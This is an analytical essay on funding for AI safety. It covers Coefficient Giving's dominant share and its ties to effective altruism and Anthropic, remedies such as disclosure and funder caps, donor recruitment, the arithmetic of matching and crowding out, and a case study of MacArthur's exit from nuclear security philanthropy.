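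His figures show which causes receive the money, but not whether the recipients belong to the movement. Some recipients work at established institutions. For instance, Coefficient has funded Percy Liang at Stanford to build a test of AI models' hacking skills, and a centre at Georgetown University that tracks AI investment and computer chips. But it also pays for courses and fellowships that bring people into AI safety, and many of those people will later apply for its grants. To settle the question, someone would have to classify the recipients by their ties to the movement and weight them by grant size.

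Robinson replies that it is wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and that global health has received much more money for many years. That may well be true of past giving, but it is much less certain for 2026, when Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety. Singer points to $1.4 billion that donors have directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and says that effective altruists were right to warn about AI a decade ago. Robinson and Singer respond well to people who call the movement a cult, but they don't address Davis's complaint about who gets the AI money.

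The charge that the movement is too close to AI companies is harder to dismiss. Williams (2026) makes it in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, and also argues that the movement is too willing to hand the future over to AI and that humanists should lead instead. Some of the ties are personal. Karnofsky, who started Open Philanthropy's AI programme, now works at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, who led the Open Philanthropy team that studied how much was at stake in advanced AI, left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's models (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The fortunes that AI companies have created also tie the movement to the industry financially.

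The AI safety field is divided over Anthropic. The day before the company's listing, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement against the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Outsiders who treat the whole field as Anthropic's ally or enemy will therefore misjudge many of the groups in it.

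Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that effective altruism has no leader, even though its story sometimes goes untold. Without a leader, nobody can adopt a rule on conflicts of interest for the whole movement, so each funder and grantee has to deal with its own conflicts.

### Remedies for an unwelcome link

Changing the name is the easiest remedy. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a growing number of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The label experiments suggest that changing the name helps slightly with the public, at least in Britain. It helps much less with anyone who investigates. Less than a year after Coefficient Giving adopted its new name, Scribner's article called it an "EA-linked organization" and gave its old name. A new name is more convincing when something else changes too,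 such as the sources of money or the people who choose the grants.

Disclosure tells a donor what the link is and lets her decide how much it matters. A useful statement would name every funder that supplies more than, say, 10% of the budget, and any staff or board members with a financial interest in an AI company. It should also explain what funders can see or change before publication. In a small example from an individual, Carlsmith told readers that the communications teams at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic had seen his post before he published it, and that he spoke only for himself. A group that discloses its links will still lose some donors, and disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

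An independent board can limit a funder's control. It helps most when its members have no ties to the main funder and can refuse a grant, publish an unwelcome result or dismiss the director. Even then, a group that gets 80% of its money from one source has strong reason not to offend it. Coefficient's grantees address this dependence directly by limiting any one funder's share, but such limits work only if other donors exist.

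A university host offers a name that trustees already trust, along with peer review and rules on research conduct. It is probably the best of the four for technical research, because a programme officer at a science foundation knows how to make a grant to Stanford. It suits advocacy badly, since universities usually avoid campaigning. Critics can also still trace the money, and they may find it even easier to allege "infiltration" when a distrusted funder pays for work under a respected institution's name.

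A health foundation that wants a second opinion on the AI testing team could combine these remedies fairly cheaply, without having to form an opinion on effective altruism. It could ask who funds the team, pay a university laboratory to repeat some of the tests, and require the team to publish the results whatever they are.

### When hiding the link costs more

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group would lose a tenth of the foundations it approaches if it named its main funder, and half if it hid the funder and was found out. Hiding the funder would then lose it fewer foundations on average only if the chance of discovery were below 20%. For a group funded by Coefficient, the chance is surely far higher, because Coefficient publishes many of its grants and hostile researchers have already mapped them.

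Critics also object to concealment itself. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of attracting people with global poverty, then moving them on to AI risk. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an insider's post, complains that much of the movement adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX. The industry's supporters have the same problem. Model Republic's story about the influencers was newsworthy mainly because most of them had not disclosed that they were probably being paid.

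Anthropic's case shows that denying a link to effective altruism can do little to stop others from making it. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", and an early employee, Amanda Askell, said it was not a theme of the company. Both statements may be sincere, but the White House memo still put the Amodeis at the centre of the movement. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that some of the company's newly rich staff were effective altruists "hiding in plain sight".

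Many donors would want to know who else is funding a project, and some would decide differently if they knew. The AI testing team should therefore name its main funder in the proposal, so that the programme officer can explain the connection to her board before it appears in the press. A laboratory's proposal need not open with its funders' philosophy, and people are entitled to reject a label that does not describe them.

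## How new donors are recruited, and whether their money adds to the total

A group that limits any one funder's share of its budget needs other funders, and several organisations now specialise in finding them. They focus mostly on people who already want to give and need to know where, and rarely start with people who doubt that AI is dangerous. In 2025 Open Philanthropy called its efforts to interest individuals and foundations not yet convinced about catastrophic risks "nascent".

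### Personal advice

Coefficient Giving set up a partnerships team in 2024 to advise donors other than Good Ventures. The team will build a grant portfolio for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to AI safety, help them assess a proposal, or introduce them to experts. The advice is free, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*, the team works with more than two dozen donors on AI safety and biosecurity and is not raising money for Coefficient's own funds.

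Most donors Coefficient Giving advises already follow AI closely and want their gifts to be cost-effective. It wanted its new adviser to enjoy dinners, conferences and happy hours in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many such people live. These events are a sensible way to meet engineers with newly valuable shares, but they probably won't reach people like a trustee of a health foundation in Ohio.

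Coefficient Giving directed at least $200 million from these donors in 2025, but that figure covers all causes, so the amount for AI safety is smaller. The figure also includes any money that donors would have given anyway. If someone who had already decided to give $5 million to AI safety asks Coefficient where to send it, the $5 million counts as directed without increasing the field's total funding, though it may be better spent.

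Longview Philanthropy has advised rich donors since 2018, and in 2025 it expected the amount it directs to grow beyond $100 million a year, according to Longview's *Head of Development Operations*. It works mostly with people who could give far more than Coefficient's minimum. For donors who want to put more than $100,000 into reducing AI risk, Longview looks for projects that the largest funders are unlikely to fund fully, or that can only take money from certain donors, such as those from a particular country.

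Longview has its own staff and donors, but it depends partly on Coefficient for funding. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) records a grant of $15.2 million towards Longview's operating costs, following another in 2023. If the 2024 grant covered two years, half of it would equal about 13 cents for each dollar of the $60 million that Longview moved in 2025. That is a low cost if the donors are new, but it also means that the field's largest funder pays for much of the search for other donors. Longview can still disagree with Coefficient about a grant, but a serious dispute would put this funding at risk.

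Founders Pledge recruits from a different group, entrepreneurs who have promised to give but may have no interest in AI risk. Its catastrophic risks fund directed just over $1 million to frontier AI projects in the first half of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*. Coefficient committed more than 300 times as much in August alone. But money from an entrepreneur who would otherwise have given it to a school is more likely to add to the field's total than money from an AI researcher who already has favourite laboratories to fund.

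### Teaching donors about the risk

Longview Philanthropy also tries to recruit new donors. It says that its advisers hold invitation-only meetings between philanthropists and experts, and that three donors it introduced to the Giving Pledge went on to sign. The pledge is a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. It doesn't commit them to any cause, so AI safety could eventually receive a lot of their money or very little.

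Tyler John's online guide *The Foundation Layer* reaches donors who have no adviser. John works at the Effective Institutions Project, a nonprofit that focuses on how institutions make decisions. According to Longterm Wiki's entry on the guide, it argues that AI that can do everything humans can may be only a few years away. It warns of loss of control, new weapons and concentrated power, and proposes spending on technical research, talent, defensive technology, limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities, and a wider distribution of power. An appendix lists funds and advisers to contact. Geoffrey Hinton called the guide "extremely useful" for any philanthropist interested in the subject.

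The guide uses few of the moral arguments that divide effective altruists from everyone else, at least in its introduction, which cites the Cold War and philanthropists' part in keeping the peace. But it also says that seven companies account for 24% of global GDP, which would be close to the output of the whole American economy. The figure probably compares the companies' stock market value with the world's annual output, which doesn't show their share of that output. A sceptical trustee who noticed this would have reason to doubt the guide's forecasts, which are much harder to check.

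Readers persuaded by the guide can give to a fund that John manages. Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists the same five areas, including model audits and defences against pandemics started with the help of AI. The page gives no total raised, so it's hard to tell whether the guide has brought in new donors or mainly helped people who were already looking for somewhere to give.

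### Pooled funds and co-funding

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund raised $30 million from several donors in its first three years, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. One person runs the fund, so donors have to trust that person, but they don't need to learn the field or wait for Coefficient.

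Longview's private AI fund is for donors with at least $100,000 to give. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that it raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. Some delay is normal while staff investigate grants, but grantees had received only the $11.1 million. Longview also runs a public fund for smaller donors, which covers several catastrophic risks and has 2,000 donors, according to the title of Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

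For comparison, Coefficient Giving recruited a dozen partners to its pooled fund against lead poisoning, and together they committed more than $125 million, an average of over $10 million each. Lead has a large advantage with ordinary donors because a blood test shows whether a child has been exposed. Coefficient can evidently raise large sums from outside donors when the cause is easy to measure.

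In co-funding, each donor keeps its own money and staff but agrees to support the same work. This may suit mainstream foundations better than a pooled fund, because their boards still approve every grant. Longview already works this way with the Carnegie foundation in a $10 million consortium on nuclear weapons. Similarly, a health foundation could pay for the biological part of an AI testing programme while Coefficient paid for the rest, and neither would have to accept the other's reasons for funding it.

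### The arithmetic of matching

A group's limit on its main funder can work like a matching offer, because each outside dollar lets it accept more from that funder. If the limit is a share *s* of the budget and the group has raised *x* dollars elsewhere, the main funder's contribution *y* can be at most *s*(*x* + *y*), which gives

y = x × s/(1 − s)

The amounts for four possible limits are:

| Main funder's maximum share | Unlocked by $1 of outside money | Total the group receives |
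|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 | $1.33 |
| 40% | $0.67 | $1.67 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $3.00 | $4.00 |

A stricter limit on the share of a group's budget that can come from Good Ventures makes the group more independent, but it must then raise more from other donors, and each dollar they give unlocks less. Coefficient Giving says an outside dollar can unlock about one dollar from Good Ventures, the ratio that a limit of one half would produce.

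The AI testing team needs $300,000. If it limits Coefficient to 40% of its budget, it must raise $180,000 elsewhere before it can accept the full $120,000 from Coefficient. Until then, each outside dollar allows the team to accept another 67 cents from Coefficient. After that, if the team needs no more than $300,000, each additional outside dollar replaces one of Coefficient's. An early donor can therefore increase the budget considerably, while a later donor who gives the same amount may only replace Coefficient's money.

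The calculation also assumes that the main funder wants to give more than the limit allows. If Coefficient thinks a group has enough money, it will not give more when the group finds another donor.

Coefficient has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find new donors, and Founders Pledge advertised a chance to double donations during the giving season. Before relying on such an offer, a donor should ask what would happen to the matching money if she gave nothing. If it would go to the same group anyway, the match only changes how the appeal is presented. If it would go to another AI safety group, her gift redirects the matching money within the field without increasing it.

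### What "2–5 times" compares

Coefficient estimates that outside donors can do two to five times as well as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, the least promising one that Good Ventures is still willing to make. The estimate does not compare outside donors with Good Ventures' average grant. If the average grant were three times as good as the marginal one, outside donors would do about as well as Good Ventures does overall.

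Matching can explain part of the multiple, but less than it first appears. Let *v* be the value of a dollar to the group, measured against a dollar of Good Ventures' marginal spending, and let *m* be the number of Good Ventures dollars that one outside dollar unlocks. Those *m* dollars would otherwise have done some good elsewhere, so the gain from moving them is only *m*(*v* − 1). The outside donor's multiple is

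M = v + m(v − 1)

If the group is as good as the marginal grant, *v* is 1 and the multiple is also 1, whatever the size of the match. With a dollar-for-dollar match, the group must be 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant for the multiple to be two, and three times as good for it to be five. These ratios are much less startling than the headline range.

There is no match when Good Ventures will not fund a group at all, as with some conservative policy organisations. The group then has to be two to five times as good as the marginal grant. One informal estimate among effective altruists was that the bar for groups outside Good Ventures' scope was 1.5 to 3 times higher in a recent round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That supports the lower part of Coefficient's range, though both are judgements rather than measurements.

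In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a commenter who has helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund argued roughly that a funder with a billion dollars to spend should have filled gaps this good already. He named five organisations, including the model evaluator METR and the training programme MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient was appealing for staff when it could simply fund those organisations.

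Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient replied that a good group might still have a funding gap for several reasons. It might be seeking money from other funders, which is scarcer. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for an overworked staff member to review its renewal. Or more money might let it do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.

The value of filling one of these gaps depends on why the group is short of money. Giving to a group that needs independent money could well achieve the multiple Coefficient describes. Giving to a group in the queue mostly gets it money sooner, because Coefficient would have funded it later. If Coefficient is right that a group falls below its standard, a donation there does less good than Good Ventures' marginal grant, so the multiple is under one. A donor therefore can't expect a multiple of two to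 five just by finding groups that are short of money.

The adviser also has an interest in the answer. Coefficient Giving's *Managing Director, Philanthropic Advisory* gives the new team the goal of more than quadrupling the money it directs from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $1 billion a year, and claiming a high multiple helps it reach that goal. However, Coefficient earns no fee from the advice, and the claim is unflattering to its main partner, since it implies that some of Good Ventures' grants do only a fifth as much good per dollar as others on offer. The bigger problem is that Coefficient chose both the grants and the measure used to compare them, and outsiders cannot see the comparison. It could publish a sample of its recommendations with the expected results, then two years later ask reviewers who do not know which donor funded each grant to rate the grants.

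The estimate dates from October 2025, and Good Ventures has greatly increased its giving since. The multiple for the remaining gaps may have risen if Good Ventures has moved down its list to weaker grants, but it has fallen if the new money went to filling the gaps. New donors will also take the best opportunities first, so Anthropic employees who ask for advice later should expect a lower multiple than those who asked earlier.

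### When one gift displaces another

Crowding out is the fall in other donors' giving that follows when one donor gives more. If a new donor gives *g* and the others withdraw a share *c* of that amount, the field gains

g(1 − c)

A new gift of $10 million adds $7 million to the total if other funders withdraw 30 cents for each new dollar, and nothing if they withdraw the full amount. The amount withdrawn per new dollar is *c*, which is negative when the gift attracts more money. For example, suppose a group accepts no more than half its budget from its main funder, who would give more without that limit. A $10 million gift from someone else lets the main funder give another $10 million, so *c* is −1 and the group gains $20 million.

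*c* can be very different for a group and for the field. Suppose another donor gives a laboratory $1 million, so Coefficient cuts its own grant to the laboratory by the same amount. The laboratory gains nothing, but the field still gains the full $1 million if Coefficient spends the money on another AI safety project. The field loses only if the money goes to another cause or stays in the bank, and staying in the bank is a real possibility. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars go unspent for another year.

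Economists have measured crowding out mainly by studying government grants to charities. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, James Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) followed more than 8,000 American charities and found that private donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government money. Donations fell mainly because the charities cut back their fundraising; donors hardly reacted to the grants themselves. With a *c* of 0.75, a $10 million gift would add $2.5 million to the total.

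A later study by Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith (2014), *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, compared British charities that won lottery grants with others that had applied unsuccessfully. It found no crowding out overall, and small charities benefited more. Both groups had applied, so the results don't simply reflect differences between charities that seek grants and those that don't.

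Neither result transfers easily to AI safety. Most charities raise money from many donors who know little about the charity's other income, whereas an AI safety laboratory may have three funders who talk to one another every month. Those funders look for neglected work, so they may deliberately leave a well-funded laboratory to others, which would increase crowding out there. But few AI safety groups run mailings or fundraising events that they could cut. A director who receives a large grant is more likely to stop calling a health foundation that might have given $100,000 in a year or two.

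The field's totals show no sign of large withdrawals so far. In 2026, Coefficient will probably give more than twice as much to AI safety as it did in 2025, and other funders about five times as much. This is consistent with new money displacing nothing. But rapid progress in AI probably led all of these donors to give more at once, and Coefficient might have increased its giving even more if it had remained almost the only funder.

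### The argument that diversification was nearly impossible

In December 2024 effective altruists debated on their online forum whether the movement's medium-sized and large organisations could diversify their funding at all in the next few years. The pessimists relied mostly on figures for 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave $691 million and the other funders they counted gave about $87 million, which made Open Philanthropy's share 89%. If all of that money went to the movement's organisations, and they had no other funders, Open Philanthropy's average share of their budgets, weighted by size, also had to be 89%.

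A group with a budget of $300,000 could rely on Open Philanthropy less than average, because one or two individuals could replace its funding. An organisation with a budget over $5 million basically could not, and those between $500,000 and $5 million would struggle. If every organisation had taken no more than half its budget from Open Philanthropy, the $87 million from other donors could have supported total spending of only $174 million, a cut of 78%.

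New donors also seemed unlikely to appear soon. The pessimists estimated that the movement had about 10,000 members, a tenth of whom took well-paid jobs in order to donate. Even committed ones could together give perhaps $25–50 million a year. Only about a hundred people or families in the world could give on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna. The pessimists favoured mostly accepting the dependence, while looking for new funders over the long term, spending a little less and charging for some services.

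Several people replied that the count was too narrow because it left out $318 million given through GiveWell. It did so partly because many of GiveWell's donors do not consider themselves effective altruists, but diversifying funding requires donors who care about the results and not the movement. Including that money would have reduced Open Philanthropy's share to about 63%, or somewhat more after removing any double counting. GiveWell's donors mostly give to global health, however, so their money helps a malaria charity much more than an AI laboratory.

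Others said that many organisations had never seriously tried to raise money outside the movement. Approaching outside foundations might take years, they said, but the money would be especially valuable because it would otherwise have gone to less effective work. Someone pointed out that donors who avoid the effective altruism label do not appear in such counts even when they fund the same work. The reply was that one more such donor might lower Open Philanthropy's share only from 89% to 85%. Lightcone Infrastructure had just raised more than $1.1 million in a month after losing Open Philanthropy's support.

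*Funding diversification is a tradeoff* makes a more modest case for caution. The most sympathetic donor is also the easiest to ask, so turning to others nearly always takes more fundraising time or makes the organisation smaller. A director who spends a quarter of her week seeking foundation grants has that much less time for research. A funder can change this by setting a firm limit on the share of a grantee's budget it will provide, since the grantee then has no easier way to raise the rest.

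In the best reply, one participant guessed that Anthropic's founders and early staff had at least $1 billion set aside for the movement's causes, and complained that hardly anyone discussed it. The guess now looks very low, although most of the money is still in shares the owners cannot yet sell.

The pessimists' sum can be repeated for AI safety with the later figures.

| Field and year | Other funders ($ million) | Largest total with a limit of one half ($ million) | Actual or expected total ($ million) |
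|---|---|---|---|
| Movement's causes, 2023 | 87 | 174 | 778 |
| AI safety, 2025 | 154 | 308 | 554 |
| AI safety, 2026, as forecast | 793 | 1,586 | 1,793 |
| AI safety, 2026, cautious | 368 | 736 | 1,368 |

*The cautious row assumes that Longview moves half of what the* Bulletin *forecasts and that the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to AI safety.*

The pessimists were right that the field could not have stayed anywhere near its actual size in 2025 if every group had taken no more than half its budget from Coefficient. Under the main forecast for 2026, the field could meet that limit and nearly keep its size. The change would come from AI-company money and from donors whom Longview recruited or advised. Only the cautious forecast leaves out most of this money, and under it the field would still have to cut about half its spending.

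Large organisations still find it hardest to reduce their reliance on Coefficient. To keep Coefficient's $160 million grant to half of its income, the new alignment group Resolution would have to raise another $160 million elsewhere, more than all other funders combined gave to the whole field in 2025. Medium-sized groups have better prospects than the pessimists expected. An average grant from Longview's private AI fund would cover half the budget of a group that spends $1.2 million a year, though the group would then depend on two funders, one of which helps fund the other.

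## What happened when nuclear security lost its largest funder

Of the catastrophic-risk fields that mainstream foundations funded for decades, nuclear security is the most similar to AI safety. The MacArthur Foundation gave the field about $550 million over 40 years and then stopped.

### How the foundations came in

From 1974 to 1982, the Ford Foundation and two Rockefeller funds spent about $7 million building up anti-nuclear groups, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*. More donors followed as the Cold War grew tenser. The Ploughshares Fund began coordinating donations to peace groups in 1981, Carnegie started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, and MacArthur started its peace and security programme in 1984. The world then had about 70,000 nuclear weapons, and President Reagan was talking about building more.

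The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* credits the programme largely to the personal commitment of one trustee, Jerome Wiesner, a former White House science adviser. Few young people had entered the field since the Vietnam War, according to Benedict, Platz and Schlater's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*. Wiesner wanted graduate students who would ask established scholars "rude questions", so MacArthur paid for university fellowships and for research by journalists and activists. It also paid for American scientists to take measurements on a Soviet warship that carried cruise missiles.

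Carnegie concentrated on scholarship and on meetings between American and Soviet experts. Ploughshares, which passes on other donors' money, does more to support advocacy. Its *Our Grantees* lists the Arms Control Association's work with Congress and a network of physicists who talk to legislators.

The foundations' best-known success is the 1991 Nunn-Lugar law, which paid for dismantling Soviet weapons. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) traces their part in it. In 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a think tank, $5 million over five years, much of it for research on how the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on security. Carnegie funded a Harvard team's study of the Soviet arsenal. In November 1991 Senator Nunn and a colleague had to withdraw their first proposal for aid. Six days later the director of the Harvard study briefed Nunn and Lugar, and within two weeks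 of the withdrawal the Senate had passed a new version by 86 votes to 8. By 2009 the programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads.

Soskis thinks Nunn might have got such a law without the foundations, since both senators were already working on a similar plan and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. But he thinks it would almost certainly have taken longer, and the delay could have mattered a great deal because the Soviet state was collapsing.

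### The "big bet" and its evaluation

Julia Stasch took over MacArthur in 2014 and replaced many of its 18 programmes with a few "Big Bets", each meant to achieve a major change within a limited time. The nuclear one focused on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which nuclear weapons require. MacArthur hoped for a more stable system of treaties by 2025 and a global agreement by 2030 to stop making these materials and eliminate existing stocks. Between October 2014 and June 2020, it made 228 grants to 88 organisations for this purpose, totalling $100.8 million.

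The plan depended on governments wanting agreements. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, MacArthur put more money into protecting existing treaties, but the United States still withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and two arms control treaties with Russia.

MacArthur had hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to evaluate the strategy. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) found that grantees had produced credible policy ideas, kept unofficial talks going and contributed to a few national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But it described most of the progress on treaties as "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline without reversing it, and found no clear path from the grants to the goals for 2025 and 2030.

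The evaluators did not determine why. The political climate may have been too hostile, the data too limited, or the strategy's logic incomplete. The evaluation covered only this strategy, so it doesn't show that nuclear grantmaking in general is a poor use of money.

A five-year review is a harsh test for this kind of work. If an opening like the one in 1991 had a 5% chance of coming in any year, there would be a 77% chance of none in five years (0.95⁵), however well prepared a programme's grantees were. Over 40 years, there would be an 87% chance of at least one.

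### MacArthur's exit and the reasons for it

At the end of 2020, MacArthur decided to leave nuclear security. In February 2021 it published the evaluation's findings and told grantees of its decision by email. "We certainly weren't expecting it", John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

MacArthur phased out its funding gradually, spending another $30 million or so on a "capstone" programme to help core organisations, bring in new people, question the theory of nuclear deterrence and study the risks of expanding nuclear power. According to *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* (Kalionzes and Schlater, 2023), the foundation made its final grant decisions in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and began to threaten nuclear use. The last payments were due at the end of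 2023, and the last projects were to finish in mid-2024.

MacArthur staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explained the decision in *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*. They wrote that the grantees had done valuable work but could reach the strategy's goals only under the right political conditions. The staff expected Joe Biden's presidency to help, but probably not enough within the Big Bet's time frame.

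Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that MacArthur had supported, put more weight on changes inside the foundation. John Palfrey had become MacArthur's president in 2019 and was reviewing its priorities. The board's knowledge of nuclear issues had faded since the Cold War. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for almost a decade, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares. By the middle of that year, Rohlfing said, nobody was left at MacArthur to argue for the work. She added that the foundation never explained why it dropped the whole field instead of trying a different nuclear strategy.

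The two accounts are compatible. The evaluation gives a good reason to end the campaign against uranium and plutonium stocks, and the lack of champions helps explain why no other nuclear programme replaced it. MacArthur describes its Big Bets as time-limited by design, and all four have ended or have an end date. But the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) acknowledges that the nuclear Big Bet ended earlier than planned. Palfrey has since said he is confident that MacArthur will work on peace and security again in some form.

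### How far funding fell

The only yearly funding totals that cover the funder's exit are second-hand. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a prediction market question from about 2022, lists totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a grants database.

| Year | Total ($ million) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 | |
| 2017 | 72.9 | +59% |
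| 2018 | 83.7 | +15% |
| 2019 | 49.8 | −41% |
| 2020 | 33.5 | −33% |
| 2021 | 27.2 | −19% |

Annual funding fell by $56.5 million between 2018 and 2021, and $50.2 million of that drop (89%) occurred before MacArthur disclosed that it was leaving. MacArthur was giving $15–20 million a year, so even an immediate, complete withdrawal could not have caused a fall of this size. Other large funders had left earlier. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, made its last grants under a seven-year nuclear programme in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

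Part of the swing may come from bookkeeping, because multi-year grants can distort yearly totals, as they do in AI safety. For instance, one MacArthur grant to the campaign group Global Zero in 2022 was $700,000 for 28 months of work, or $300,000 a year. Averaging over three years removes much of this effect. Average annual funding fell 45%, from $67.5 million in 2016–2018 to $36.8 million in 2019–2021. Funders may not have reported all their 2021 grants when the list appeared, but using the 2020 figure for 2021 would still give a fall of 42%.

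The 2018 peak is doubtful. The *Peace and Security Funding Index*, which Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group also produce, put nuclear issues at only $37 million that year, according to an article on Carnegie Corporation of New York's website. The Index explains that the Map also covers American government grants, which may account for the gap. If the lower figure is right and the 2020 total is mostly private money, foundations' giving hardly fell before the exit.

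In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Alexandra Toma, who then ran the funders' group, put private nuclear funding at about $47 million a year, with about $15 million of it, roughly a third, from MacArthur. MacArthur estimated its own share at about 45%. Toma expected Longview Philanthropy's new nuclear programme to add about $10 million a year, leaving a gap of only $5 million from 2024. Founders Pledge had started from an estimate of more than $7 million, according to *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, which describes the $2,000 grant that paid for Toma's report.

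Manifold's list ends in 2021, so it does not cover the period after MacArthur's payments stopped. The best estimate is that the field lost $15–20 million a year from MacArthur, or perhaps $5–10 million a year after counting Longview's new funding. Longview is an effective altruist funder, so MacArthur's exit also made the field more dependent on that movement.

### What happened to grantees, staff and research

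The 2024 capstone evaluation is the fullest account of the aftermath. Ten organisations that MacArthur considered essential to the field received $12.8 million in flexible support while they looked for other money. All ten tried to raise funds, and nearly half found at least some replacement funding. Most were anxious but hopeful about the future, a couple felt confident, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis.

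Groups that had relied more on MacArthur suffered more. Tierney called his centre "very stable" and said it would adjust. Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said the exit was disruptive but that she was grateful for the three years' notice.

Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". There is little evidence of one, because the evaluation does not count jobs lost or organisations closed. But a few grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its capstone money on bringing in new people like them, so some of its last investment may have been wasted.

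MacArthur gave $4.3 million to scholars looking for alternatives to deterrence, but two years was not enough for much rigorous research, and they were still writing when the evaluation ended. The evaluators held their last interviews in July 2024, about seven months after the final payments were due, so their findings would not cover later closures and departures. They also worked for MacArthur and spoke to many of its grantees, who had reason to soften their criticism of a foundation that might return to the field.

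### The 2025 consortium

In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor announced a consortium with up to $10.2 million to give over two years. Carnegie coordinates it and promised up to $4 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025).

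The first round drew nearly 500 applications. In January 2026 the members chose 12 projects and gave them $5.44 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists each project's funders. Longview backed ten, Carnegie eight and Founders Pledge one. Six had support from both Carnegie and Longview, including $600,000 for MIT to study how inspectors could check that nobody has put nuclear weapons in space. An old mainstream foundation and an effective altruist funder can evidently agree on many projects when both know the subject.

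Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation joined in time for a second round. That round offered grants of $50,000 to $1 million and closed to applications on 29 May 2026, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today’s Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The consortium's $5.1 million a year matches the gap Toma predicted but may not have filled it, since Carnegie and Longview might have given much of this money to nuclear work anyway. Carnegie also announced grants of its own, worth $3.2 million in October 2025 and $8.2 million in January 2026. Together with the consortium's first round, that is at most $17 million in four months, about as much as MacArthur alone used to give in a year. The consortium pays for specific projects, while MacArthur's capstone gave core organisations flexible support that could cover salaries and rent between projects.

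### Whether philanthropy's share matters

Some effective altruists doubt that MacArthur's exit did much harm, because governments pay for most work to reduce nuclear risk. One rough estimate puts spending from all sources at $1–10 billion a year, with an average of about $4 billion. Private donors' $47 million would be 1.2% of that average, and MacArthur's $15 million less than 0.4%. If all this money funded similar work, an extra dollar would achieve about as much after MacArthur's exit as before, and new donors would have no special reason to step in.

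Philanthropy's share ranges from 0.5% to 4.7%, depending on which spending is counted. Toma compares philanthropic funding with the $63.4 billion that the American government spends each year, which would put the share below 0.1%, but that figure is for nuclear forces and is a poor measure of spending on making war less likely.

Toma replies that private and public money pay for different things. Governments pursue their own security, so somebody else has to pay for research that questions their policies. Government research money usually supports the government's own programmes. For example, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons awarded two university consortia $50 million over five years for science that supports its work against the spread of weapons, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA grants nonproliferation-related funds to two university consortia* (2024). Officials also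 can't easily hold unofficial talks, which are useful partly because no participant speaks for a government.

If this is right, the important figure is philanthropy's share of the funding for independent analysis and unofficial diplomacy. If private donors pay for 80% of that work, losing a third of their money would cut its funding by about 27%. If they pay for 10%, the cut would be about 3%. Nobody seems to have measured this share. Even in the single case of the Harvard team's study of the Soviet arsenal, Soskis could not establish whether the team would have done the work with university money alone.

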